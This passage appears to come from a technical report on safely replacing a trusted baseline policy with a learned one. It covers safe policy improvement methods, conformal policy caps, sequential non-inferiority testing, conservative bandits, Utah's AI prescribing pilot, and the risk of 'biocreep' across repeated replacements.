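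On two of five simulated problems, a grid and a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, this reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. A separate step removes any action whose best possible result is worse than another action's worst. That step reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100 on two problems and had no effect on the other three.

Sharing records also means that an unlucky sample distorts the estimate for every pair in the group. On three of the problems, the worst runs lost more than they did with ordinary SPIBB, though raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within ζ, but ζ was very large. For 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41.4 with N = 200 and 19.1 with N = 1,000, while the gap between winning every round and losing every round is only 40 if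 each round is worth one point either way.

### When the baseline itself is dangerous

SPIBB copies the baseline's behaviour wherever data are scarce, even where that behaviour is dangerous. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that removes actions that may lead to harm before SPIBB is run. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which count as success, and which moves between states are possible.

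The shield estimates the probability of each move from the records and puts an interval around it. With n records and an allowed error probability of δ_T for each move, the interval extends

√[ln(2/δ_T) / (2n)]

on either side of the estimate. For each action, the method then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates the chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching success. It removes the action if that chance exceeds a limit.

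Suppose δ_T is 0.001 and a repair has caused no damage in 100 records. Its worst-case probability of damage is still about 19.5%, just under the 20% limit that Galesloot and colleagues used for three of their four test problems. Meeting a 1% limit would take about 38,000 records without damage, largely because the formula is crude for rare events. An exact calculation like the one behind the 3/n rule would need only about 690. Galesloot and colleagues chose the formula for its simplicity and mention that tighter ones exist.

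They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with N set to 3 or 7. The shield generally helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pac-Man game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a simulated frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data usually failed to reach the goal but almost never fell in.

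The 20% limit applies to each decision separately and assumes that all later actions are the safest possible. A policy that takes a 20% risk five times in a row has a 67% chance of harm, even if the shield allows every step. If no action in a state meets the limit, the method permits those closest to it, and the safety guarantee no longer covers that state. The improvement guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline. If the shield removes a risky but effective repair, the new policy could outperform the shielded baseline but still resolve fewer reports than the original rules.

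### Small steps instead of counts

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, don't use counts, because almost every state is new when inputs are rich, such as images. Their method limits how much a policy can change in one update. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, an action that the policy takes 5% of the time can end up between 4.5% and 5.5% after one update. Raising it to 50% would take at least 25 updates.

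The system also learns a model that predicts rewards and next states. The real gain from an update is at least the gain that the model predicts, minus a slack ζ. This slack is proportional to the model's average error on data from the current policy, multiplied by

1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)

where D is the largest ratio of new to old probability. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 20 for a policy that does not change, 29 for D = 1.05 and 120 for D = 1.1. The guarantee disappears at D = 1.11.

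The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages larger changes but does not strictly prevent them. On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, it scored higher overall than PPO, a standard training algorithm, and DeepMDP, a method that learns a similar model. This is evidence that a policy can learn well in small, controlled steps. We can learn little about overrides from this result, because DeepSPI was compared with other training methods and not with a trusted policy already in service. DeepSPI also learns from its own actions, so the company would have to let the policy handle real reports while it is still changing.

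### Conformal Policy Control

A company with a finished challenger may prefer not to retrain it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, leave the challenger as it is and limit how far the system can follow it. The user states a tolerance r for the average loss, where a loss might be 1 for a failed repair and 0 for a successful one. The system then acts according to

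π_capped(a|s) ∝ min[π_challenger(a|s), β × π_baseline(a|s)]

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The cap β limits the ratio of the challenger's probability of an action to the baseline's. The system behaves like the baseline when β is very small and like the challenger when β is very large.

Suppose the baseline resets 90% of machines and applies a quick patch to the other 10%. Resets fail 8% of the time and patches 28%, so the baseline fails on 10% of reports. The challenger patches 80% of machines because patching is faster, and it fails on 24%. The company sets r to 15%, the baseline's failure rate plus a margin of 5 points. (Prinster and colleagues do not discuss non-inferiority margins; this way of choosing r comes from drug trials.) A policy that patches 35% of machines would fail on exactly 15% of reports.

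The company doesn't know the true failure rates, so it has to choose β from the baseline's records. It starts with the lowest cap and raises it step by step. At each step it gives every record a weight w, the capped policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's, and checks that

(Σ wℓ + w_max × B) / (Σ w + w_max) ≤ r

Here ℓ is the recorded loss and B is the largest possible loss. The terms with w_max add an imaginary record with the largest weight and the worst outcome, as a precaution for the next case. The company stops at the last cap before the inequality fails.

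With 1,000 records, in which 72 of 900 resets and 28 of 100 patches failed, the highest permitted cap is about 1.01 and the system patches 34% of machines. With 250 records in the same proportions, the imaginary record has more weight and the system patches 30% of machines.

The system chooses a repair by rejection sampling. It draws a repair from the challenger and accepts it with probability β divided by the ratio for that repair, or always if the ratio is below β. If it rejects the repair, it draws again. The challenger is eight times as likely to patch as the baseline, so the system accepts only about 13% of proposed patches, but accepts every proposed reset. It needs about 3.3 proposals per report. Rejected proposals are never run on a machine, so they use only computing time.

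The guarantee is

expected loss ≤ r + max(r, B − r) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one record is replaced by another. If that change is 1%, the limit in the example is 15.85% rather than 15%. The extra term is easy to overlook, because the paper's summary speaks only of enforcing the user's tolerance.

The guarantee limits only the expected failure rate, which is an average over all the sets of records that the company might have collected. Any one set may make patches look safer than they are. In the example, the true failure rate would exceed 15% for about four in ten sets of 1,000 records, usually by one or two percentage points. High-Confidence Policy Improvement would limit the probability of such a result to δ, but the resulting policy would be more cautious. Prinster and colleagues say that neither kind of guarantee is better in every respect.

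The method assumes that the baseline's average loss is within r, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that the company can calculate both policies' probabilities for any action. Each policy must also give a nonzero probability to every action the other might take. A fixed rule fails this condition because it gives zero probability to every action it doesn't choose, and β times zero is zero however large β is.

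Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

- In medical question answering, the aim was to remove false claims from a language model's answers. The method kept the share of false claims at or below every target, while retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment tested only the underlying calibration method. It adjusted a filter on finished answers and did not cap a policy.
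- In active learning, a program chose which examples to learn from, and some examples were off limits. On three datasets the capped policy kept violations at the 20% target and still reduced prediction errors, in some cases by more than the uncapped policy.
- In a simulated version of molecule design, a small language model proposed sequences, many of which were infeasible. Without a cap, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%. With one, it followed the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap at all.

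In the last two experiments a violation only wasted an attempt, so a tolerance of 60% could be useful. None of the three experiments shows how the method performs at a tolerance of one accident in 10,000. At that level, the imaginary worst case alone would use up the entire tolerance until the company had about 10,000 records, even for a policy identical to the baseline.

The cap also does not depend on which actions are harmful. It restricts any action the challenger takes much more often than the baseline, so it would limit an excellent new repair as much as a bad one. The losses affect only the overall level of β.

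### Stopping when plausible policies disagree

Records from one site may be a poor guide to another, however many there are. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert in one environment and then must work in another. It has the expert's states and actions from the first environment, but only the states from the second. The company would be in this position if it had the error logs from a new site but not the repairs that engineers there had chosen.

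Many policies may fit the old records perfectly and still disagree about a new situation. The learner picks one of them to act and a small group of others as validators. It continues as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. (Goel and colleagues call the acting policy the base policy. It is the learned one, so it corresponds to the challenger, and the expert corresponds to the baseline.)

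The main difficulty is choosing validators that will disagree with the learner before the expert would. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random from the same pool and labels one "expert" and the other 19 "validators". On any run, at most one of the 20 can be strictly the first to disagree with the learner, and each is equally likely to be that one, so the expert disagrees before all the validators at most one time in 20. Although the real expert is not drawn at random, the minimax theorem from game theory turns this argument into a way of choosing validators that works whichever policy in the pool is the expert.

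Goel and colleagues prove two upper bounds for deterministic policies, one on how often the learner stops in the familiar environment and one on its extra cost in the new environment before it stops. For a pool of a million policies and δ = 0.05, with 10,000 recorded runs from each environment, the bounds are 18% for the stopping rate and 71% of the largest possible cost for the extra cost. With a million runs from each, they fall to 1.6% and 6.8%. The length of a run affects the bounds only by changing the largest possible cost and the size of the pool.

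Policies that act partly at random may differ slightly at every step, with no single difference large enough to cause alarm, so the method adds up the differences and stops when the total reaches a limit. This takes more data. Halving the permitted error requires at least eight times as many records of the expert's actions, compared with four times for policies without randomness.

There is no general limit on how often the learner will stop in the new environment. If the new site is very different, the learner may hand over almost every report, which would be safe but would save the company nothing.

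Relying on imitation also limits the method's use for overrides, because the guarantee compares the learner with the expert and treats a departure from the expert's choice as a danger. This suits a challenger that is a cheaper copy of the baseline. If the company wants a challenger that makes better repairs than the engineers' rules, it has to permit some disagreement with those rules, and validators cannot identify which disagreements are improvements.

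### What a monitor gains and loses by partial override

A partial override limits the damage from a mistake. If the challenger handles 20% of reports and is 10 percentage points worse on those, the overall resolution rate falls by only 2 points. A partial override also lets the company benefit from the challenger on common faults without waiting for evidence on rare ones.

But the potential gain is smaller too, and the baseline may keep the cases that most need a better policy. In the earlier example with routine and hard reports, the hard ones were a fifth of the total but accounted for 6 of the baseline's 10 failures per hundred. A challenger confined to routine reports could prevent at most the other 4. If the records of hard reports stay scarce, the rules will keep making the same mistakes on them.

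Overriding only some cases also makes testing harder. The overall resolution rate dilutes any loss on the overridden cases, as it does with reports that a monitor hands back, so it is a poor basis for extending the override to more cases. To decide whether to extend it, the company should set a margin for the overridden cases alone and randomise only those between the two policies. If it needs the usual 565 reports for each policy and only one report in five is eligible, it would have to wait for about 5,650 reports.

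Finally, a case may return to the baseline too late. A failed reinstall may leave a machine in a condition the engineers' rules have never handled, where their past success rate does not apply. Goel and colleagues address this in a second version of their guarantee, which compares performance over the whole run, including the expert's work after the handover, with performance if the expert had acted from the start. The company can do the same by assigning whole reports at random and comparing their final outcomes, whichever policy made the last repair.

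## Testing while the challenger is running

During a live trial, results arrive one report at a time. The company wants to stop a bad challenger before it leaves hundreds of machines broken, and to approve a good one soon, since every extra week of testing delays the savings. But the sample sizes given so far apply only if the monitor runs its test once, after a number of reports fixed in advance. A monitor that tests after every batch, and approves the challenger the first time it passes, makes more mistakes than the test allows for.

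### What five looks do to the error rate

Suppose the company plans a trial with 1,000 reports per policy and a margin of 5 points, but tests after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 reports. At each look it calculates

Z = (D̂ + M) / SE

and approves the challenger if Z is above 1.96. This is the non-inferiority test from earlier in another form. With M = 0 it becomes a superiority test, so a sequential method built to test for superiority can usually test for non-inferiority if the company adds M to the observed difference.

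A challenger that is exactly 5 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing at the first look, and each later look gives it another chance. If the five looks used separate data, it would pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.975⁵ = 11.9%. But each look includes all the earlier reports, so the values of Z at looks j and k have a correlation of √(j/k), and a challenger that fails at 800 reports will usually fail at 1,000 too. Numerical integration over the five correlated values gives the true figures:

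| Looks so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the challenger has passed | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 7.1% |

Looking five times nearly triples the error rate. As the number of looks grows without limit, the error rate approaches 100%, because random swings eventually carry Z above any fixed threshold.

Stopping because of bad results does not have this problem. Ending the trial early and keeping the baseline cannot increase the chance of adopting a bad challenger. The company can therefore switch the challenger off whenever it likes, although it will sometimes reject a good one.

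### Spending the error rate gradually

Drug trials often use group-sequential tests, which raise the threshold at each look so that the total chance of a wrong approval stays at 2.5%. The designers choose a spending function, which states how much of the 2.5% the test may use by the time a given share of the data is in. They then calculate the thresholds in order, assuming the challenger is exactly M worse. They set the first threshold so that Z exceeds it with the probability allowed for that look. They set the second so that the probability of failing the first look and passing the second equals the amount allowed for the second look, and so on.

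Lan and DeMets proposed this approach in 1983. One of their functions spends almost nothing early on. If t is the share of the planned reports collected so far, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, the error rate spent by then is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

The table applies this to the fault reports. The last column uses the standard error for two policies that both resolve about 90% of them.

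| Reports per policy | Error rate spent so far | Threshold for Z | Lowest observed difference that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00005% | 4.88 | +9.6 points |
| 400 | 0.04% | 3.36 | +2.1 points |
| 600 | 0.38% | 2.68 | −0.4 points |
| 800 | 1.22% | 2.29 | −1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 2.03 | −2.3 points |

To pass at the first look, the challenger would have to resolve nearly every report. By the last look, the threshold is almost the same as the −2.4 points a single test would accept, so the extra looks barely reduce the chance of passing. A challenger as good as the baseline still passes about 96% of the time, and the trial needs about 680 reports per policy on average instead of 1,000.

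The company can also move or add a look, because each threshold depends on the share of data collected and not on a fixed schedule. But it must not choose the timing based on the results. For example, adding a look when the challenger seems about to pass would break the guarantee.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A software monitor can check the results after every report, and planning thousands of looks in advance is awkward. Anytime-valid tests keep a running measure of evidence, E, which starts at 1. The monitor takes reports in pairs, one handled by each policy, and scores each result r as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After each pair it updates

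E_new = E_old × [1 + ξ × (r_challenger − r_baseline + M)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a pair counts, and the monitor must set it before receiving that pair's results. The monitor approves the challenger when E reaches 1/α, which is 40 for an error rate α of 2.5%.

If the challenger is worse by M or more, the bracket averages at most 1, so E behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $40 is at most one in 40. If it were higher, stopping at $40 would give the gambler more than $1 on average, which is impossible in such games. Ville's inequality is the general form of this result. Because it bounds the chance of *ever* reaching the threshold, the monitor can check E any number of times.

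With M = 0.05 and ξ = 0.25, each pair multiplies E by 1.2625 if only the challenger succeeds, by 0.7625 if only the baseline succeeds, and by 1.0125 if they tie. If the challenger resolves 85% of reports and the baseline resolves 90%, the multiplier averages exactly 1.

If the challenger also resolves 90%, the test needs roughly 550 pairs on average with the best choice of ξ. But about one trial in nine would still be undecided after 1,000 pairs, compared with one in 25 for the group-sequential test. A real test would be somewhat slower because the monitor has to learn a good ξ from earlier pairs.

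Because ties increase E, assay sensitivity matters as much here as in a fixed-size test. If a broken grader marks every repair as successful, every pair is a tie, and E reaches 40 after 297 pairs however bad the challenger is.

Stopping early has drawbacks even when the error rate is correct. The difference observed at that point tends to overstate the challenger's advantage, because a lucky run is one reason for an early pass. The trial will also have covered fewer weeks and fewer kinds of fault. A company that cares about rare accidents should set a minimum number of reports for that endpoint and keep collecting them after the challenger has passed on the average outcome.

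### Fewer trials for robots

Robotics researchers have a strong reason to stop early, because someone usually has to reset the scene after each attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials. Researchers who find no clear winner are tempted to add a few more trials and test again, which inflates the error rate just as repeated looks at the data do.

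STEP compares two policies by success or failure. The evaluator chooses a maximum error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the decision depends only on the number of trials so far and how many times each policy has succeeded. STEP divides the possible combinations of these counts into three regions: declare the new policy better, declare the baseline better, or continue. An optimisation makes the two stopping regions as large as it can while keeping the error rate below the limit for every pair of equally good policies. If the trials reach the maximum without a decision, STEP gives no verdict. It needed up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

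Recording only success or failure discards information, since a robot that completes most of a task counts the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces N-SCORE, an anytime-valid test for scores between 0 and 1. It uses the update rule above with M = 0 and chooses ξ by estimating the distribution of scores from earlier trials. Adding a margin would turn it into a non-inferiority test, but the paper tests only for superiority.

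An evaluation of N-SCORE used existing data on robots doing household and workshop tasks, such as clearing a counter. It compared a policy that had broad prior training with one trained only on the task in question. The graded score was the share of subtasks completed. The table shows how many trials each method needed across five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots. If a method reached no decision on a task, the total includes all the trials allocated to that task. WSR is an older anytime-valid method.

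| Method | Simulated trials | Trials on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample size | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, graded progress | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, graded progress | 604 | 260 |

WSR did about as well as N-SCORE with the same graded scores, so most of the extra saving over STEP comes from the scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. The savings also come from easy comparisons. One simulated task stayed undecided to the end and accounts for 400 of N-SCORE's 598 trials.

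N-SCORE has a clearer advantage with continuous scores. In a comparison of four robot policies, it told all of them apart with 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and could not separate two of them. On a set of seven simulated control tasks, N-SCORE needed about half as many trials as WSR to compare two learning algorithms, but nearly all of the difference came from a single task. (The paper's theorem on error control describes the probability that the null hypothesis is true after a rejection. What the method limits is the probability of a rejection when the null hypothesis is true.)

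For the fault reports, graded scores would be risky if the margin is defined in terms of completed repairs, because partial credit is useful only if it reflects what the company loses. A challenger that always finishes five of six repair steps averages 0.83, while one that finishes every step on 80% of reports and does nothing on the rest averages 0.80. Yet the first challenger leaves every machine broken, and each one still needs a $40 visit.

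### A budget instead of a verdict

A sequential test still sends many reports to the challenger before anyone knows how good it is. Bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results, can limit the losses from this exploration. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a set baseline at every point in time.

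*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the constraint as a formula. In the notation used here, for every number of reports t,

total expected reward over t reports ≥ (1 − κ) × t × V(baseline)

where κ is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to risk. Each use of the baseline earns more than the floor requires, and *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls the accumulated surplus a "conservative budget". Before trying something new, the algorithm checks whether the total would stay above the floor even on a pessimistic estimate. If not, it uses the baseline.

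Suppose the floor is 85 successes per hundred reports, so κ is 5/90, or about 5.6%. Every report that the baseline handles adds 0.05 to the budget. At first the challenger might resolve nothing, so one trial could reduce the budget by 0.85, which takes 17 baseline reports to replace. Once the lower bound on the challenger's success rate reaches 60%, a trial reduces the budget by only 0.25, or five baseline reports. When the lower bound reaches 85%, trials no longer reduce the budget and the challenger can run freely.

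The budget protects the company's total during learning, whereas a non-inferiority test limits the chance of approving a bad challenger. A challenger that resolves 80% of its reports could handle half of all reports indefinitely without breaking the floor, because the average would be exactly 85%. An algorithm designed to maximise reward would eventually use this challenger less, but the constraint does not require that.

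A large surplus also permits a long run of failures. After the baseline has handled 100,000 reports, the budget is 5,000 successes, which covers more than 5,800 failures in a row. A company that cannot accept such a run needs a separate limit on recent losses, for example over the past week.

Wu and colleagues constrain expected reward, which averages out luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the reward actually received, and assumes for simplicity that the baseline always earns the same known amount. The engineers' rules don't earn a fixed amount, and if they failed on the first report, the company would be below its floor before it had tried the challenger. When the task involves sequences of actions, switching back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, because the baseline may take over in a bad situation,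 as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

The company can combine the two approaches by using the budget to set how many reports enter the trial each day and a sequential non-inferiority test to decide whether the challenger may take over. Within the trial, the monitor should still assign reports to the two policies at random. Otherwise, one policy could look better only because it handled more reports during an easier week.

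### Guardrails in online experiments

Internet companies already run non-inferiority tests on live systems. They randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and look for an improvement in a success metric, such as sales. They also check that the new version does not make guardrail metrics, such as loading time or crashes, much worse.

Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* describes a team that accepts up to 50 milliseconds of extra loading time. If the new version adds 20 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from 5 to 35, it passes even though it is measurably slower. An interval from 5 to 65 would be inconclusive because it includes delays above 50. The team sets this margin by deciding how much delay it would accept in return for a gain elsewhere. The margin corresponds to the drug regulators' M2, the largest acceptable loss, but there is no M1, the effect the existing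 treatment is assumed to have over placebo.

Spotify advises beginners to start with a simpler test that only looks for clear harm, and to move to non-inferiority tests after about a dozen experiments, when they know how much each metric varies and can set a margin for tolerable loss. Harmful changes pass if the margin is too wide, and frustrated teams remove the guardrail if it is too narrow. The simpler test, however, can miss real harm in a small experiment, just as a result of "no significant difference" can. That risk may be tolerable for a music app, but a company testing an override would do better to use those early experiments to measure variation while the baseline stays in control.

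With several guardrails, Spotify adjusts the power of each test and leaves the significance level alone. This is right because extra guardrails, like the separate test for severe harm, reduce power without raising the type I error rate. Spotify gives a different reason, the danger of missing a real deterioration, which it calls a false negative. In a non-inferiority test, though, approving a harmful version is a false positive. For an 80% chance of passing all five guardrails, each test needs a power of about 96%. For a fault-report guardrail with a 5-point margin, that raises the required sample from 565 reports per policy to about 990.

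### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators sometimes release a challenger in stages, with less supervision at each stage. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reported that Utah would let an AI from Nolla Health write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes a 12-month easing of the rules and disclaims any implied approval of the technology.

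ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan, in which two physicians independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the last.

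To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. By the 3/n rule, if no serious events occur in 100 patients, the upper bound on their rate is about 3%. With 500 patients, it is about 0.6%. Those bounds would be alarming for a dangerous drug, but this AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. These restrictions do more to prevent serious harm than the number of patients does.

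Even the 3% bound applies only to the AI and its reviewers together, because in the first stage physicians can prevent serious events by stopping bad prescriptions before patients receive them. The prescriptions that physicians reject or change show how the AI performs on its own. If physicians agree with exactly 95 of 100 prescriptions, the AI meets the target, but its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10%.

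Agreement is also an indirect measure of quality. A physician may approve a reasonable proposal even if they would have chosen something better, and the approval doesn't show whether the patient's skin would have improved more under a physician's own plan. A non-inferiority test would need a group of similar patients treated by physicians, a margin for the difference in results, and enough time for the treatments to work. An easier first step would be to add some deliberately unsuitable prescriptions to the queue before release and count how many the reviewers catch.

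Once reviewers check only a sample, mistakes without an obvious side effect can continue for a while. If physicians check a random 10% of prescriptions and recognise every mistake they see, nine bad prescriptions will go unchecked, on average, before they catch one.

Utah set stricter targets for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. If no serious events occurred, the upper bounds on their rate would be 1.2% and 0.3%. The AI may not change a dose, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects. These cases are rare, so the 1,250 requests may include very few of them, and a high overall rate of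 agreement would be weak evidence that the AI recognises them.

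## Repeated replacement and gradual decline: biocreep

The tests described so far are designed for a single replacement. A company that retrains its model every few months faces the same decision each time, and each challenger it approves becomes the baseline for the next. If the test allows each new policy to be slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up to a large decline even when every test result is correct. Medical statisticians call this biocreep.

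In the running example, the engineers' rules resolve 90% of fault reports and a restart resolves 60%. Suppose the company always tests against the policy now in use, with a margin of 5 points, and each approved challenger loses almost the full 5 points. The resolution rate then falls like this:

90% → 85% → 80% → 75% → 70% → 65% → 60%

After six replacements, the rules' 30-point advantage over restarting the machine is gone, and the company would be paying for a learned model that does no better than a restart.

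### How quickly the losses add up

Six consecutive losses of nearly 5 points are unlikely when the tests are small, because a challenger that is 5 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. But with 565 reports for each policy, a challenger that resolves 88% instead of 90% passes about 36% of the time. If every new challenger is 2 points worse than the policy it would replace, the resolution rate falls from 90% to 80%, which doubles the failures, after about 17 challengers on average.

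More data speeds up the decline. With 10,000 reports for each policy, a challenger that is 2 points worse passes almost every time, so five such challengers are enough to lower the rate to 80%. The tests are working correctly, since they limit only the chance of accepting a loss of 5 points or more.

Biocreep differs from the errors that build up over many tests. If the company runs independent tests of 20 challengers that are each exactly 5 points worse than the engineers' rules, at least one passes about 40% of the time, even if the reference never changes. A stricter threshold for each test makes these wrong approvals rarer, but it only slows biocreep, because a challenger that is worse by less than the margin will still pass once there is enough data.

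Whether the resolution rate drifts up or down depends on the mix of challengers. With 565 reports per policy, a challenger that is 2 points better than the current policy passes 98% of the time, and one that is 2 points worse passes 36% of the time. If half the challengers are of each kind, the resolution rate rises by about 0.6 points per challenger on average. It falls only if more than about 73% of challengers are worse. That could easily happen if the company mainly wants to save money and each new model is smaller than the last.

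### Does biocreep happen in medicine?

*Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2007) describes a case in which biocreep nearly occurred. Doctors give antifungal drugs to patients who have a fever and too few white blood cells, in case they have a hidden fungal infection. The trials of the first such drug had fewer than 100 patients and did not reliably show a benefit. A second drug matched it, with a success rate of 49%. In the next trial, the third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients and the second drug in 30.1%. The interval for the difference was −12 to −0.1 percentage points. An FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate in 2001. With a non-inferiority margin of 15 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have been tested against it.

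Antibiotic trials often used a 15-point margin. Fleming calculates that in such a trial, with 300 patients and an established drug that cures 80%, a new antibiotic could pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 points lower. One whose true cure rate was 10 points lower would pass 18% of the time. After generations of non-inferiority trials, the FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of three conditions: middle-ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Fleming suspects that some of them do not help patients. This is weak evidence of a decline, because ear and sinus infections often clear up without treatment and the earliest antibiotics may not have helped much either.

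Medical devices may be more exposed than drugs, because manufacturers replace them often. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, gives coronary stents and implantable valves as examples. Many of these trials had margins that allowed more than 1.5 times as many bad outcomes, although the new device had no clear advantage to make up for the loss. Three replacements in a row that each used up a margin of 1.5 would multiply the rate of bad outcomes by about 3.4.

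Poor assay sensitivity makes decline more likely. Mo and colleagues calculated acceptance probabilities for a chain of four treatments, each 10 points worse than the one before, with a margin of 10 points. If all patients follow their assigned treatment, even the first has only about a 2% chance of acceptance. If 30% of each group switches to the other treatment, the fourth has a 7% chance of becoming the standard, although it is 40 points worse than the original. A monitor that returns a random 60% of the challenger's reports to the baseline dilutes the difference by the same amount.

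Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. For each trial they estimated the "likelihood of degradation", which is the probability that a treatment is truly worse than the standard, by any amount, given that it has passed. They simulated each trial 10,000 times with its own margin and sample size. The true effects came from a normal distribution that they had to assume, and the results depend heavily on it:

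| Assumed share of new treatments that are worse | Average share among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

Gladstone and Vach focus on the middle scenario, in which the median likelihood of degradation was 56% and the likelihood exceeded 50% in 64% of trials. They propose a third limit, M3, the widest margin that keeps this likelihood below 50% in that scenario. For a standard treatment that succeeds 90% of the time, M3 is 4 or 5 points, depending on the planned power, so the company's 5-point margin is close to the limit. In the simpler example above, if 69% of challengers were 2 points worse and the rest 2 points better, about 45% of those that passed would be worse.

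Trial results suggest that the middle scenario is too gloomy for medicine as a whole. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) found that new treatments did about as well as standard ones on average. Those that passed did not seem to be systematically less effective, though Soonawala and colleagues warn that unpublished failures could have skewed the result. Trial registers partly guard against this bias because they also list trials that never reach a journal. For *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011), Beryl and Vach found results for 63 of 74 completed trials in a US register. The average effect slightly favoured the new treatments, and Beryl and Vach concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average".

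Gladstone and Vach acknowledge these findings and accept that the scenario with 50% worse treatments may be more realistic. They note that an average over all of medicine can hide a decline in one field. The evidence supports biocreep as a possibility in particular fields, but not as a general trend. An organisation replacing its own policies resembles a single field more than all of medicine, and its challengers may well be worse on average if it chooses them for their low cost.

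### Simulated series of drug trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials to find which conditions cause a decline. The first trial compared a drug with placebo, and patients on placebo had bad outcomes at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, in which each new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's effect. On its own, this rule would permit a steep decline, since three successive drugs that each preserve half of the previous one's effect leave one eighth of the original.

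Steep declines were rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson called a drug ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug. In the worst setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 6% of series and a harmful one in 1%. In most settings, both figures were below 1%.

Two features of the simulation help explain this good result. A new drug became the standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's, so a drug that passed but looked weaker went on sale without becoming the next standard. The quality of new drugs also didn't depend on that of the current standard. Neither condition would hold for a company that replaces its baseline with every challenger that passes and builds each new model by trimming the previous one.

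When the constancy assumption failed, the results were worse. In one version, the share of patients who could benefit from this class of drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45% over the series. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of series, and a harmful one in up to 4.9%. Larger trials helped less than before. With five times as many recorded outcomes per trial, the worst rate for ineffective drugs was still 10.2%.

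Everson-Stewart and Emerson then made new drugs slightly weaker, on average, than the current standard, so their quality fell whenever the standard's did. This version is the closest to a company that keeps trimming its latest model. In one setting, the share of series with an ineffective drug rose from 0 to 23%, and 13% approved a harmful drug. When the analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the standard drug's effect, these figures rose to 44% and 28%.

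An overestimate in the first trial carries over into every later comparison. In one of the settings with falling benefit, the series that later approved an ineffective drug had overestimated the first drug especially badly. Their average estimate was that placebo patients had bad outcomes at about 1.93 times the rate of patients on the first drug, compared with 1.74 in the other series. The company would face the same danger if it set M1, the assumed advantage of the engineers' rules over a restart, from a lucky month that made the rules look better than they are.

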